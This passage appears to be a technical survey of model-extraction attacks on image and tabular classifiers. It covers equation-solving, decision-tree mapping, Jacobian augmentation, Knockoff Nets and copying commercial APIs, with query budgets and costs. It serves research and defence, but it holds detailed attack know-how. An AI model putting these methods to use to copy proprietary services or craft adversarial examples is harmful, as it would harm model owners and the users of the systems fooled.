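A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether size is above 40, and ends at a leaf that holds the output. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence score, so there is no smooth formula to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence score to identify the leaf, since two inputs with different scores must have reached different leaves.

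In their example, the tree uses colour and size, which ranges from 0 to 100. The attacker sends a red item of size 50 and notes which leaf it reaches. Changing only the size, to 0 and then to 100, leads to other leaves, and bisection finds the changes at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries each of the other colours. Together, these queries reveal all the conditions for reaching the first leaf and provide inputs that lead to unexplored leaves. The attacker repeats the process from each of those inputs.

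The method can miss a question when two leaves share a score. A second version avoids much of this problem by leaving features blank, which BigML allowed. The service then stopped at the first question about a blank feature and returned the score for that point in the tree, so the attacker could map the tree from the top down. On eight public BigML trees, this version took between 1,150 and 29,609 queries and agreed with the victim on at least 99.7% of test inputs. It was especially useful for a tree that predicted how people like their steak, where 193 leaves shared only 28 distinct scores. Agreement on that tree rose from 92% with the first version to 100% with the second.

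### Three retraining strategies for hard labels

A service could block both attacks by returning only labels. Rounding the probabilities is a weaker defence. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to equation-solving, and even with two places it still did far better than the best label-only attack. For services that return only labels, Tramèr and colleagues trained substitute models on labelled queries and compared three ways of choosing the queries.

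The baseline drew inputs uniformly at random. Line-search retraining bisects between inputs with different labels, as Lowd and Meek did, and trains the substitute on the points it finds near the boundary. Each bisection step queries the victim, so the search finds the victim's boundary, although Juuti and colleagues later described it as a search for the substitute's. Adaptive retraining does use the substitute's boundary. It trains a substitute on random inputs, picks new inputs about which that substitute is least certain, and repeats.

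Adaptive retraining did best on linear models. With 827 queries on average, it produced copies that matched the victim model on more than 99% of inputs. Lowd and Meek's attack overtook it at about 2,050 queries, enough for a full line search on every feature. Adaptive retraining also worked when the service computed the features itself, which prevents the attacker from running line searches on them directly.

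With several classes, line searches were no better than random inputs, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. Adaptive retraining still helped. On the small neural networks, neither strategy did much better than random inputs. The table shows the average number of queries and the agreement that Tramèr and colleagues reported for each kind of victim.

| Victim | With probabilities | With labels only |
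|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on uniform inputs |
| Support vector machine with curved boundary | Not available | 2,050 queries, over 99% |

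Chandrasekaran and colleagues later reduced the number of queries adaptive retraining needed against support vector machines. They generated many random points on the attacker's own machine and sent the target only the one closest to the substitute's boundary, which made the attack 5 to 224 times more efficient.

### Why the inputs did not have to be realistic

An attacker who knows the victim's model family, such as logistic regression, is missing only the parameters, which are the same for every input. In the two-feature example, (0, 1) might describe a customer who could not exist, but the victim computes that customer's probability with the same $w_2$ and $\beta$ that it uses for real ones. An answer for any input therefore constrains the victim's behaviour on all inputs, and once only one set of parameters fits the answers, the attacker has the whole model. If the victim were a lookup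 table with a separate entry for each input, the attacker would learn nothing about (3, 2) from the answer for (0, 1).

This holds for images too, if the model is simple enough. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face classifier that applied logistic regression directly to 10,304 pixels and had 412,160 parameters. With 41,216 queries, the copy's probabilities came within about 0.001 of the victim's, both on real faces and on random pixels. The usefulness of random pixels as queries depends on how closely the victim's treatment of them is tied to its treatment of real pictures. A linear model uses the same weights for both.

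Knowing the model family helps an attacker a lot. When Tramèr and colleagues copied the 530-parameter model as if it were a neural network with 1,000 hidden units, ten times as many queries gave only 99.5% agreement. An attacker who is unsure of the family can try several on the same set of answers and keep the one that fits best.

These attacks have limits even against simple models. If an input is so extreme that the service rounds its probability to 1, the log-odds are infinite and the equation is useless. Decision trees are another exception, because each leaf determines the output only in its own region of the input space. On a tree that classified emails as spam, the copy extracted by the first path-finding method agreed with the victim on 100% of uniformly random inputs but only 87.2% of real emails. The method had missed parts of the tree that covered almost none of the input space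 but contained about one in eight real emails.

### Deep networks in 2016

The neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues extracted had a single hidden layer, although they listed them as deep. Juuti and colleagues point out that the largest had 2,225 parameters, while the smallest network in their own later study had 486,011. The label-only attack on the small networks used 100 queries per parameter and would have cost about $54 on average at Google's minimum price. At the same rate, attacking the network with 486,011 parameters would take 48.6 million queries and cost about $24,300. Nobody had shown that the rate would hold for larger networks, and Tramèr and colleagues already doubted that larger budgets would save an attacker money on the small ones. When Juuti and colleagues reran line-search retraining on a deep digit classifier with about 100,000 queries, the copy scored 6.3% for agreement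 with the original on real digits.

The few-parameters argument does not rule out deep networks in principle, since they also have a finite number of weights, and from 2019 researchers recovered all the weights of some networks exactly. In 2016 the evidence for copying deep networks came from Papernot and colleagues, who started from real images and accepted roughly 80% agreement between the copy and the original because that was enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

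## 2016–2020: augmenting a few real examples toward the decision boundary

Papernot and colleagues first tried to copy a deep network by querying it with random noise. The substitute networks failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the victim normally receives. They then turned to real images. They assumed an attacker could collect only a hundred or so, far too few to train a good network, so they altered those images repeatedly and had the victim label each new version.

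### Jacobian-based augmentation

The Jacobian of a network is a table of derivatives that shows how each output responds to a small change in each input pixel. The attacker uses the substitute's Jacobian to decide how to alter the images. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of seed examples, such as ten images of each digit, and choose a type of network that suits the task.
2. Send the images to the victim and record its labels.
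3. Train the substitute on all the labelled images.
4. For each image, find out how each pixel affects the substitute's output for the victim's label. Brighten the pixel by a fixed amount $\lambda$ if that raises the output, and darken it by $\lambda$ if brightening would lower the output.
5. Add the altered images to the set and return to step 2.

If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds of augmentation, the next set is

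$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x F_{v(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho\,\}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the victim's label for the image $x$, $F_{v(x)}(x)$ is the substitute's probability for that label, and $\nabla_x$ lists the derivatives of that probability with respect to each pixel. The function sgn replaces each derivative with +1 or −1, so each pixel's value changes by the same amount, however strongly it affects the output. Papernot and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

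Each round doubles the set, so $n$ seeds become $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. A hundred seeds grow to 6,400 queries in six rounds and 102,400 in ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can let the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and afterwards alter only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. The random choice uses a technique called reservoir sampling, and the total becomes

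$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

The researchers first tested the attack on a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them, which labelled 94.97% of digits correctly. They began with 150 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The copy's accuracy was 24.86% before augmentation, 80.36% after four rounds and 81.20% after six. When they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a trackpad, accuracy rose from 18.70% to 67.00% in six rounds. The MNIST attack made more queries (9,600 against 6,400), but its copy had already reached 79.18% after 4,800, so the number of queries does not explain the gap. Unlike the trackpad digits, the MNIST starting images came from the same collection as the test digits.

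### Which way the step goes

Accounts of this method usually describe it as moving images toward the decision boundary, but the original formula does the opposite. It adds the gradient of the output for the assigned label, which makes the substitute more confident in that label. Juuti and colleagues, who reran the attack two years later, wrote it with the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the substitute's output fits the label. For a label $c$, the usual loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\ln F_c(x)$, so

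$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{F_c(x)}\,\nabla_x F_c(x)$$

Since $F_c(x)$ is positive, the two gradients have opposite signs at every pixel.

Suppose the victim labels a two-pixel image, (0.5, 0.4), as "3", and the substitute gives "3" a probability of 60%, which rises when the left pixel gets brighter and falls when the right one does. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the original formula produces (0.6, 0.3), which might raise the probability to 77%. The version with the loss produces (0.4, 0.5), which might lower the probability to 40% and so move the image across the substitute's boundary.

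A variant of the attack uses both directions. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reversed the sign of the step every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda\cdot(-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}$$

With $\tau = 3$, the images move one way for three rounds and the other way for the next three. After nine rounds, this alternation raised a copy's agreement with a deep digit classifier from 78.01% to 89.28%. It also helped against logistic regression, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour classifier, but not against a decision tree. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement with the deep network to 82.90%, which was still higher than with the original method, and used only a small fraction of the queries.

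The later version of the main paper explains the sign reversals by saying that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past black or white, so the attacker has to clip them. Another possible reason is that, with the formula's original sign, the images start to approach the boundary only after the first reversal. When Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow adapted the method to support vector machines, they put a minus sign in the formula and said they aimed to find points near the boundary.

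Most later tests of the attack use the loss gradient, so they measure a version that heads for the boundary from the first round.

### A copy good enough to fool the victim

Papernot and colleagues stressed that they designed the method to produce adversarial examples that transfer to the victim, not to make the copy as accurate as possible. The copy's decision boundaries therefore only had to be roughly right. The MNIST-based copy was wrong on almost a fifth of digits, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it, and 78.72% of those made with the copy based on trackpad digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is visible but leaves the digit readable.

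Sometimes far fewer queries were enough. After 800 queries, 96.19% of the adversarial examples crafted on a logistic regression substitute fooled a digit classifier on Amazon's service, and 88.94% fooled one on Google's. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, a type that is easy to fool. Google did not disclose its model type.

Training the victim on adversarial examples can block the attack. When the researchers trained it on examples with changes of up to 0.3, only 1.31% of the adversarial examples of that size made using the copy succeeded. When they trained it with changes of 0.15, the success rate was 38.54%.

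An accurate copy can also be poor at producing adversarial examples. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like and choose the class that makes the input most probable. They expanded 2,000 real digits into 64,000 queries with Jacobian-based augmentation, using the output gradient as in the original method. The copies classified about 96% of test digits correctly. One victim still labelled 61.93% of digits correctly when the attack used its copy's gradients, compared with 7.71% when the attack used the victim's own. The copy had learned the victim's labels for ordinary digits but apparently had different weak points.

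### The comparison at 100,000 queries

Juuti and colleagues tested whether augmentation could also produce a faithful copy if the attacker had a much larger query budget. The victims were MNIST digit classifiers with 98% accuracy and a classifier of 43 kinds of German traffic signs with 95% accuracy. The attacker had ten real images per class (100 digits or 430 signs) and could make 102,400 queries for digits or about 110,000 for signs. Neither the victims nor the substitutes started from pretrained networks. The study's fidelity score averages per-class scores so that rare signs count as much as common ones, and it can differ somewhat from the overall share of matching labels.

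They found that many of the augmented images were nearly redundant. Each round adds an altered copy of every image in the set, including the seeds. If retraining has not changed the signs of the derivatives at a seed, its new copy is identical to the previous one. In the extreme case where the signs never change, six rounds turn one seed into 64 queries but only seven different images, namely the seed and versions shifted by one to six steps.

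The loss gradient also causes a problem at the boundary. Once an image crosses the boundary, the victim gives it a new label, and the next step moves it away from that label, back toward where it started. Juuti and colleagues showed six successive steps on a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, and the standard method reached no new places after the first step. They suspected the same limitation when uniform agreement on digits stopped rising at 6,400 queries.

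One of several remedies picks another class at random and moves the image toward it, so a single image of a 3 might produce one image that leans toward 8 and another that leans toward 5. This version quadruples the set in each round and reaches 102,400 queries in five rounds. Another remedy divides each step into smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each, so different pixels can move by different amounts. The strongest attack on digits combined the two.

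The simplest alternative shifts every pixel in a colour channel by a fixed amount, without using the substitute. The direction is chosen at random for each of red, green and blue. A traffic sign may become redder and darker, for instance, but a grey digit can only become lighter or darker.

Juuti and colleagues also reran line-search retraining, the attack that bisects between computed inputs and uses no real images. The attack used a quarter of its budget on random noise and the rest on line searches. The table shows each attack's fidelity before and after it used its budget.

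| Attack | Digits, seeds only | Digits, full budget | Signs, seeds only | Signs, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-search retraining from noise | no seeds | 6.3% | no seeds | 0.2% |
| Jacobian-based augmentation, original training | 40.0% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Steps toward random classes, tuned training | 82.9% | 97.9% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Colour shifts, tuned training | – | – | 32.0% | 62.5% |

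Line-search retraining received the victim's probabilities and had the highest uniform agreement of the attacks compared on digits, yet its copy learned almost nothing about real digits. Random guessing among the ten digits would have scored about 10%. Unrealistic inputs had been enough to copy models with a few thousand parameters, but 100,000 such inputs were not enough to copy this one.

In the seed-only columns, performance depends heavily on training. Both digit attacks that used real images started with ten of each digit, but one reached 40.0% and the other 82.9%. The original attack trains the substitute briefly with fixed settings. Juuti and colleagues chose the learning rate and training time by testing values on held-out parts of the seed set, and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

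Better training therefore explains part of the improvement on traffic signs. In a separate experiment, the original kind of query reached 39.6% with tuned training, compared with 16.9% in the table, and colour shifts reached 63.9%. Slightly less than half of the 47-point gain from 16.9% to 63.9% came from training, and the rest came from the change of queries.

On photographs of signs, random colour shifts beat queries that the attacker had computed from the substitute. Juuti and colleagues suggest that these photographs varied widely in contrast, and that the shifts helped to cover the differences between the attacker's few photographs and the victim's training images. The results on digits fit this explanation. MNIST digits vary much more in shape than in brightness, and colour shifts scored 88.9% on them, about seven points below ordinary Jacobian steps with the same training.

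For adversarial examples, the ranking on traffic signs reversed. Juuti and colleagues measured targeted transfer, which counts an adversarial example as successful only if the victim assigns it the wrong class that the attacker chose. Steps toward random classes achieved 84.8%, while colour shifts achieved only 27.5%. This makes sense because a targeted attack depends on how well the copy captures which direction leads to which class, and changing an image's colour at random reveals little about that. An attacker who wants a working sign classifier would therefore choose different queries from one who wants to fool the victim.

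The two groups disagreed about some other choices. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the design of the substitute network had a limited effect on transfer, although their rates ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. Juuti and colleagues found that transfer fell in 19 of 20 mismatched pairs of victim and substitute. A substitute simpler than the victim reduced fidelity, but a more complex one usually did not. Larger steps reduced transfer in Papernot's study and improved it in Juuti's. This could be because the groups used different training methods or because they moved the images in opposite directions.

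### What a real example is worth

An attacker who can find more real images may not need all this augmentation. Juuti and colleagues used the same tuned training on real images alone and reached 93% fidelity with 50 of each digit, or 500 in total. The gradient-based attacks that started with 100 real digits and added 102,300 altered ones reached 95.1% to 97.9%. Finding 400 more real digits therefore left the attacker only two to five points short of those results, with about one two-hundredth of the queries.

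Adding 400 real digits to the first 100 raised the score from 82.9% by about 10 points, or 2.5 points per 100 queries. In the best attack, the 102,300 altered digits added 15 points, or about 0.015 points per 100 queries. By this measure, a real digit added about 170 times as much as an altered one.

But that average is misleading, because the first altered images contribute much more than the last. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured the copy's fidelity after every round of a similar attack on a digit classifier. It was 72.4% with 100 real digits, 89.8% after 800 queries and 96.3% after 102,400. The first 700 altered digits added 17 points, and the remaining 101,600 added fewer than seven. The early gain, about 2.5 points per 100 queries, is close to the rate for real digits, though the comparison is rough because the victims and training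 differed and this copy started from a lower score. An attacker with 100 digits gets most of the benefit of augmentation in the first three rounds, and after that would do far better to look for more real digits.

For traffic signs, 50 real images of each kind, 2,150 in total, gave 47% fidelity. Altering images in steps toward random classes gave almost the same fidelity, 47.6%, with 430 real images and about 110,000 altered ones, so the altered images made up for having 1,720 fewer real ones. Colour shifts did better than either, at 62.5%, which suggests that a suitable alteration can raise fidelity more than extra real images do.

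The attacker's real photographs were also less varied than their number suggests. The collection contains sequences of up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. Juuti and colleagues kept all photographs of a given sign in the same dataset, and the attacker had 2,580 photographs in total. If most sequences had 30, the attacker had photographs of fewer than 100 different signs, or about two of each kind. Photographs of fifty different stop signs would probably have been more useful than fifty photographs of the same few.

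Augmentation was much more valuable for making adversarial examples. Targeted transfer was 16% with 500 real digits and no augmentation, while the best augmented attack reached 39.3% starting from 100 real digits. On signs, it was 25% with 2,150 real images and 84.8% with the augmented attack. The two experiments made their adversarial examples in slightly different ways, but the gaps are large. Real digits are mostly clear examples of their class, so they show little about where the boundaries lie.

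### Adversarial examples as queries

An image becomes an adversarial example when it is moved toward another class until the substitute labels it differently. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) built an attack around sending such images to the victim. They tested it on image services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai, with tasks that included recognizing flowers, traffic signs and facial emotions.

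Suppose the attacker alters a photograph of a daisy until the substitute barely classifies it as a sunflower. If the victim also labels it a sunflower, the victim's boundary lies between the original image and the altered one. If the victim still labels it a daisy, the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place, and training on the victim's label helps correct it. Yu and colleagues therefore preferred altered images that the substitute classified with low confidence. An attacker can also search a pool of real images for uncertain cases, but they noted that those nearest the boundary tend to be similar, and they expected adversarial examples to be more varied.

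They compared four ways of making the examples. One existing method, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, has a setting for how confidently the substitute misclassifies the image, so the attacker can generate one that only just crosses the decision boundary.

Their own method, FeatureFool, works on the network's internal features, the numbers that a hidden layer computes from an image. The attacker picks a source image, such as a daisy, and a guide image from another class, such as a sunflower. An optimization procedure then looks for a small change to the daisy's pixels that makes its features resemble the sunflower's more than the original daisy's. If $\phi$ denotes the features, $D$ a distance, and $x_s$, $x_t$ and $x'$ the source, guide and altered images, the procedure tries to reduce

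$$\max\big(D(\phi(x'),\phi(x_t)) - D(\phi(x'),\phi(x_s)) + M,\; 0\big)$$

while keeping $x'$ close to $x_s$ in its pixels. The expression reaches zero when the altered image is closer to the guide than to the source by at least the margin $M$.

Yu and colleagues explain why boundary points are so useful by noting that $p$ suitable ones determine the whole boundary of a linear classifier with $p$ inputs. Baum and Lang's method uses the same fact, but it locates each point by querying the target itself. The adversarial examples in *CloudLeak* lie near the substitute's boundary, and they lie near the target's only to the extent that the substitute is already a good copy. The argument therefore applies better to the later rounds of an attack than to the first.

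Yu and colleagues report about 3,000 queries for their own attack, compared with about 7,000 for the original Jacobian attack and 111,000 for that of Juuti and colleagues. These figures come from attacks on different victims, and Yu and colleagues rate accuracy only as "high" or "low". Their substitutes also had a large advantage because they were networks such as VGG19, already trained on large image collections, and the attacker retrained only the last few layers. Juuti and colleagues had deliberately excluded pretrained networks from their experiments.

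The attack also uses more real images. As published, it draws a new set of images from the victim's domain in each round and alters every one, so it needs roughly one real image per query, whereas the Jacobian attack made 64 queries from each seed over six rounds. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that sent randomly chosen, unaltered images, and they concluded that adversarial examples considerably reduced the number of queries. But their attacker has far more resources than one with a hundred digits, and the figure of 3,000 reflects the pretrained network and the real images as well as the choice of queries.

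### The same queries against spiking networks

In October 2026 Moshruba and Parsa retested four of these augmentation methods on both ordinary and spiking networks. The neurons of a spiking network communicate in pulses, which saves energy on specialized chips. In the version they attacked, each pixel produces random pulses over ten time steps, and brighter pixels produce more. The same image can therefore get different labels from one query to the next, and they wanted to know whether this makes the network harder to copy.

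The attacker had ten real images per class and 102,400 queries, and received only hard labels. The substitute was always an ordinary network. The victims classified MNIST digits, items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10). Each cell of the table gives fidelity to the ordinary victim first, then to the spiking one.

| Queries | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
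|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian steps, loss gradient | 96.1% / 90.3% | 77.5% / 77.8% | 24.4% / 26.9% |
| Smaller steps, recomputed gradient | 87.0% / 90.9% | 78.7% / 77.1% | 22.6% / 28.9% |
| Steps toward random classes | 98.4% / 91.3% | 80.7% / 79.2% | 24.9% / 38.2% |
| Colour or brightness shifts | 83.4% / 88.1% | 72.8% / 73.5% | 30.7% / 35.4% |

Against ordinary digit classifiers, the results are close to those of Juuti and colleagues eight years earlier. Steps toward random classes did best, and brightness shifts did worse. The 87.0% for smaller steps is probably due more to their size than to recomputing the gradient. The changes were less than a third as large as in the ordinary Jacobian attack, and when Juuti and colleagues used steps of equal size, they found almost no difference between the two attacks.

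Copies of the spiking network were clearly less faithful than copies of the ordinary network only on digits, under two of the four methods. On photographs, they were more faithful, possibly because the spiking network was less accurate and so easier to imitate. Its main advantage was that adversarial examples transferred to it less often. With steps toward random classes, targeted transfer on digits was 50.3% for the ordinary network and 15.4% for the spiking one. Most of this protection seems to come from the randomness in its labels. Moshruba and Parsa had the attacker send each image five times and keep the most frequent label, which left enough queries for only 20,480 different images. Under the Jacobian attack, this raised targeted transfer from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the ordinary network (11.4%). Fidelity stayed at 90%, and they could not explain why it remained lower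 than for the ordinary network.

Further augmentation can also reduce fidelity, as it did with the spiking digit classifier. Under the Jacobian attack, average fidelity peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries and then fell to 85.9%, with declines in two of three runs. Moshruba and Parsa suspect that the altered images became so unlike real digits that the victim's labels for them were unreliable. Fidelity did not decline when the attacker used the most frequent of five labels, which supports their explanation.

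On photographs, every method failed against both kinds of network. After 102,400 queries, the copies matched the victim only 23% to 38% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. A likely reason is that ten photographs of dogs show very few of the breeds, poses and backgrounds that a classifier has to handle, and shifting their pixels does not produce a picture of a different dog. Handwritten digits vary much less, so ten examples of each cover more of the variation. Noise in the labels cannot be the main reason for the failure, because the ordinary victim always gave the same answer to the same image.

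From the gradient-based queries, the copy learned how the photograph classifier behaves mostly on inputs that nobody would send it. Jacobian steps gave 65.4% uniform agreement with the ordinary victim but only 24.4% fidelity. Colour shifts gave 14.6% uniform agreement and 30.7% fidelity, the highest fidelity against that victim. Pal and colleagues had reached 64% fidelity on a similar classifier by using public photographs, with about a tenth of the queries.

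## 2018–2020: querying public images unrelated to the task

Augmentation needs seed images that suit the victim model's task. In 2018, two research groups instead queried victim models with large collections of public photographs, most of them unrelated to the task. For example, a facial expression classifier was given pictures of dogs and boats and labeled each with an expression. Copies trained on these images and labels worked well on real faces.

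### Copycat CNN

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, gathered 3.42 million images, nearly all from ImageNet. They sent every image to each victim, recorded only the predicted class, and trained a copy on the results. One victim recognized seven facial expressions, another recognized nine kinds of animal and vehicle, and a third classified satellite images by whether they showed a pedestrian crossing. For comparison, they also used smaller sets of images that suited each task, such as satellite images of America and Asia for a victim trained on images of Europe. The table shows task accuracy, averaged over the classes.

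| Model | Expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Copy from unrelated images | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Copy from related images | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Copy from both | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Model trained on related images with correct labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |

The last row shows how well an attacker could do without the victim, by labelling the related images correctly and training on them. The copy trained on unrelated images did at least slightly better on every task.

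A large number of the queries for the object task were related to it, because ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, birds, ships and trucks. The results for expressions and crossings are more surprising, although the copy of the expression classifier started from a network pretrained to recognize faces, so it had useful features for the task before the first query.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) points out that the comparison between related and unrelated images is also uneven, because the unrelated sets were much larger. In an attack on Microsoft's commercial Emotion API, for example, sending the 3.42 million unrelated images cost $342.07, took almost four days and gave a copy with 34.1% accuracy. Sending 65,660 related images (faces), about a fiftieth as many, cost $6.57, took under two hours and gave a copy with 35.4% accuracy.

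The service itself scored only 35.1% on the same test. Correia-Silva and colleagues count this as a successful copy, but they did not measure fidelity, so the copy and the service may make quite different mistakes.

### The victims and image pools of Knockoff Nets

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried harder tasks with far fewer queries. Their attacker does not know the victim's design, its training data or even what its classes mean, but does receive the probability of every class. They named the four victims after the datasets they learned from and the number of classes:

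- Caltech256 recognizes 256 kinds of everyday object.
- CUBS200 recognizes 200 species of bird.
- Indoor67 recognizes 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as a casino or a prison cell.
- Diabetic5 grades the damage that diabetes has done to a retina, on a five-point scale.

All four were ResNet-34 networks, a standard design, and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In the main experiments, the substitute was also a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights.

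The attacker drew queries from one of four pools. The first, used as a reference, was the victim's own training images. The second was ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the third was a subset of OpenImages, with about 550,000 images in 600 categories. The fourth combined ImageNet, the OpenImages subset and the training images of all four victims, for a total of 2.2 million images.

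To find out how unrelated the public pools really were, the researchers compared category names by hand. If $K$ is the set of the victim's classes and $Z$ the set of categories in the pool, the overlap is

$$100 \times \frac{|K \cap Z|}{|K|}$$

| Pool | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42% | 1% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenImages | 44% | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |

These figures are minimums, because the researchers counted ImageNet's single hummingbird category as no overlap with the three hummingbird species in CUBS200. ImageNet therefore gives an attacker plenty of bird pictures, even though almost none of the 200 species has its own category there. For Diabetic5, the pool contains nothing similar.

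### Random and adaptive sampling

The simplest attack picks images from the pool at random, so it may send a bird classifier thousands of irrelevant pictures, such as dogs. Orekondy and colleagues also designed an adaptive policy that learns from the victim's outputs which parts of the pool are worth querying. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to find out by playing which ones pay best. Each image category is a machine, and the payout is a reward calculated from the victim's output.

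The categories form a tree. For ImageNet, the researchers grouped the 1,000 categories into 30 clusters of similar-looking things. At each step, the policy picks a cluster, then a category within it, and sends images from that category. Every option $z$ has a score $H(z)$, and the policy picks it with probability

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}}$$

The policy compares the reward $r$ with the recent average $\bar r$. If $z$ is the option it picked and $z'$ is any alternative, the standard version of this algorithm changes the scores as follows:

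$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha (r-\bar r)(1-\pi(z))$$
$$H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - \alpha (r-\bar r)\,\pi(z')$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of times the policy has picked $z$. (*Knockoff Nets* prints a plus sign in the second line, presumably by mistake, since a good reward for one option would then raise the scores of all the others too.)

Suppose the policy has two clusters, birds and vehicles, each with a score of 0 and so a 50% probability of being picked. It picks birds first, and the reward is 0.6 above average. The score for birds rises to 0.3 and the score for vehicles falls to −0.3, so the probability of picking birds next is about 65%.

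Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. When the bird classifier gave one ImageNet picture 82% for Lincoln's sparrow and 7% for ovenbird, the certainty reward was 0.75. The idea is that a victim tends to be confident about images like those it learned from. The diversity reward prevents the policy from sending the same kind of image forever. If $\bar y_{t,k}$ is the average probability of class $k$ at step $t$, the reward adds up the classes whose average has risen over the last $\Delta$ steps:

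$$R^{\text{div}} = \sum_k \max(0,\ \bar y_{t,k} - \bar y_{t-\Delta,k})$$

The disagreement reward is high when the substitute's probabilities $\hat y_k$ differ from the victim's probabilities $y_k$:

$$R^{\text{dis}} = -\sum_k y_k \ln \hat y_k$$

The usual advice in active learning is to query doubtful cases, but this policy was rewarded for certainty. When the researchers rewarded uncertainty instead, the policy did worse because the images that left the victim uncertain were mostly irrelevant.

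### Accuracy after 60,000 queries

The table shows task accuracy for the random strategy first, then for the adaptive one. The copies from public or combined pools used 60,000 queries.

| Source of queries | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own accuracy | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Victim's training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| All pools combined | 76.6% / 82.7% | 68.3% / 74.7% | 68.3% / 76.3% | 48.9% / 48.3% |
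| ImageNet | 75.4% / 76.2% | 68.0% / 69.7% | 66.5% / 69.9% | 47.7% / 44.6% |
| OpenImages | 73.6% / 74.2% | 65.6% / 70.1% | 69.9% / 70.2% | 47.0% / 47.7% |

The bird classifier provides the best evidence that the pool need not contain the victim's classes. ImageNet had labels for only two of the 200 species, yet a copy trained on random ImageNet pictures identified 68.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.5% for the victim. Copies were more accurate on classes that the pool contained, but Orekondy and colleagues also report accuracy above 70% on classes it lacked.

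On Diabetic5, the copy made with random ImageNet pictures kept about 73% of the victim's accuracy above chance. A model that guesses among five equally common grades is right 20% of the time, and the victim scored 38.1 points above that level while the copy scored 27.7. Without subtracting chance, the copy appears to have kept 82% of the victim's accuracy.

The adaptive policy helped most with the combined pool, where it added six to eight points for three of the victims. For the bird classifier, it needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random sampling reached with 60,000. However, this pool contains the victim's training images, and the policy learned to find them. Against the bird classifier, it first chose mainly bird images from the victim's training set, then moved to related categories such as ostriches when these ran out. Random sampling hardly benefits from the presence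 of the training images. About 6,000 of the pool's 2.2 million images came from the bird classifier's training set, so 60,000 random draws would include roughly 160 of them.

The gains were smaller with public pools, which an attacker is much more likely to have. Where accuracy improved, it rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The largest gain was for birds with OpenImages, where the policy also reached 57% accuracy with two thirds of the queries. Orekondy and colleagues' figures show that the policy lowered accuracy on Diabetic5 by 3.1 points with ImageNet and by 0.6 with the combined pool, although they write that it improved accuracy consistently. They note that the Diabetic5 model gave confident answers to every image, so the certainty reward did not distinguish useful images from useless ones. They also used whichever rewards had worked best for each type of pool, which an attacker could not know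 in advance.

### The $30 copy of a commercial service

Orekondy and colleagues then copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. They spent $30, which would buy 15,000 to 30,000 queries at the service's price of $1 to $2 per 1,000. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance on test images with manually checked labels from the service itself.

This attack queried a commercial model only with faces, because the service returns nothing for a picture without one. The queries were photographs of celebrities and faces cropped from OpenImages, and the more varied OpenImages faces gave the better copy. The attack therefore doesn't show that unrelated images can copy a commercial model, although people often cite it as proof of this.

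### Why unrelated images can work

The victim's probabilities partly explain this. ImageNet has no floppy disk category, but the Caltech256 victim labelled some ImageNet pictures as floppy disks. It gave one of them 46% for floppy disk, 18% for iPod and 6% for CD. Such a label contains information about three classes at once, in particular which ones the victim treats as alike. The substitute later assigned 74% to the correct class for a picture of a real floppy disk.

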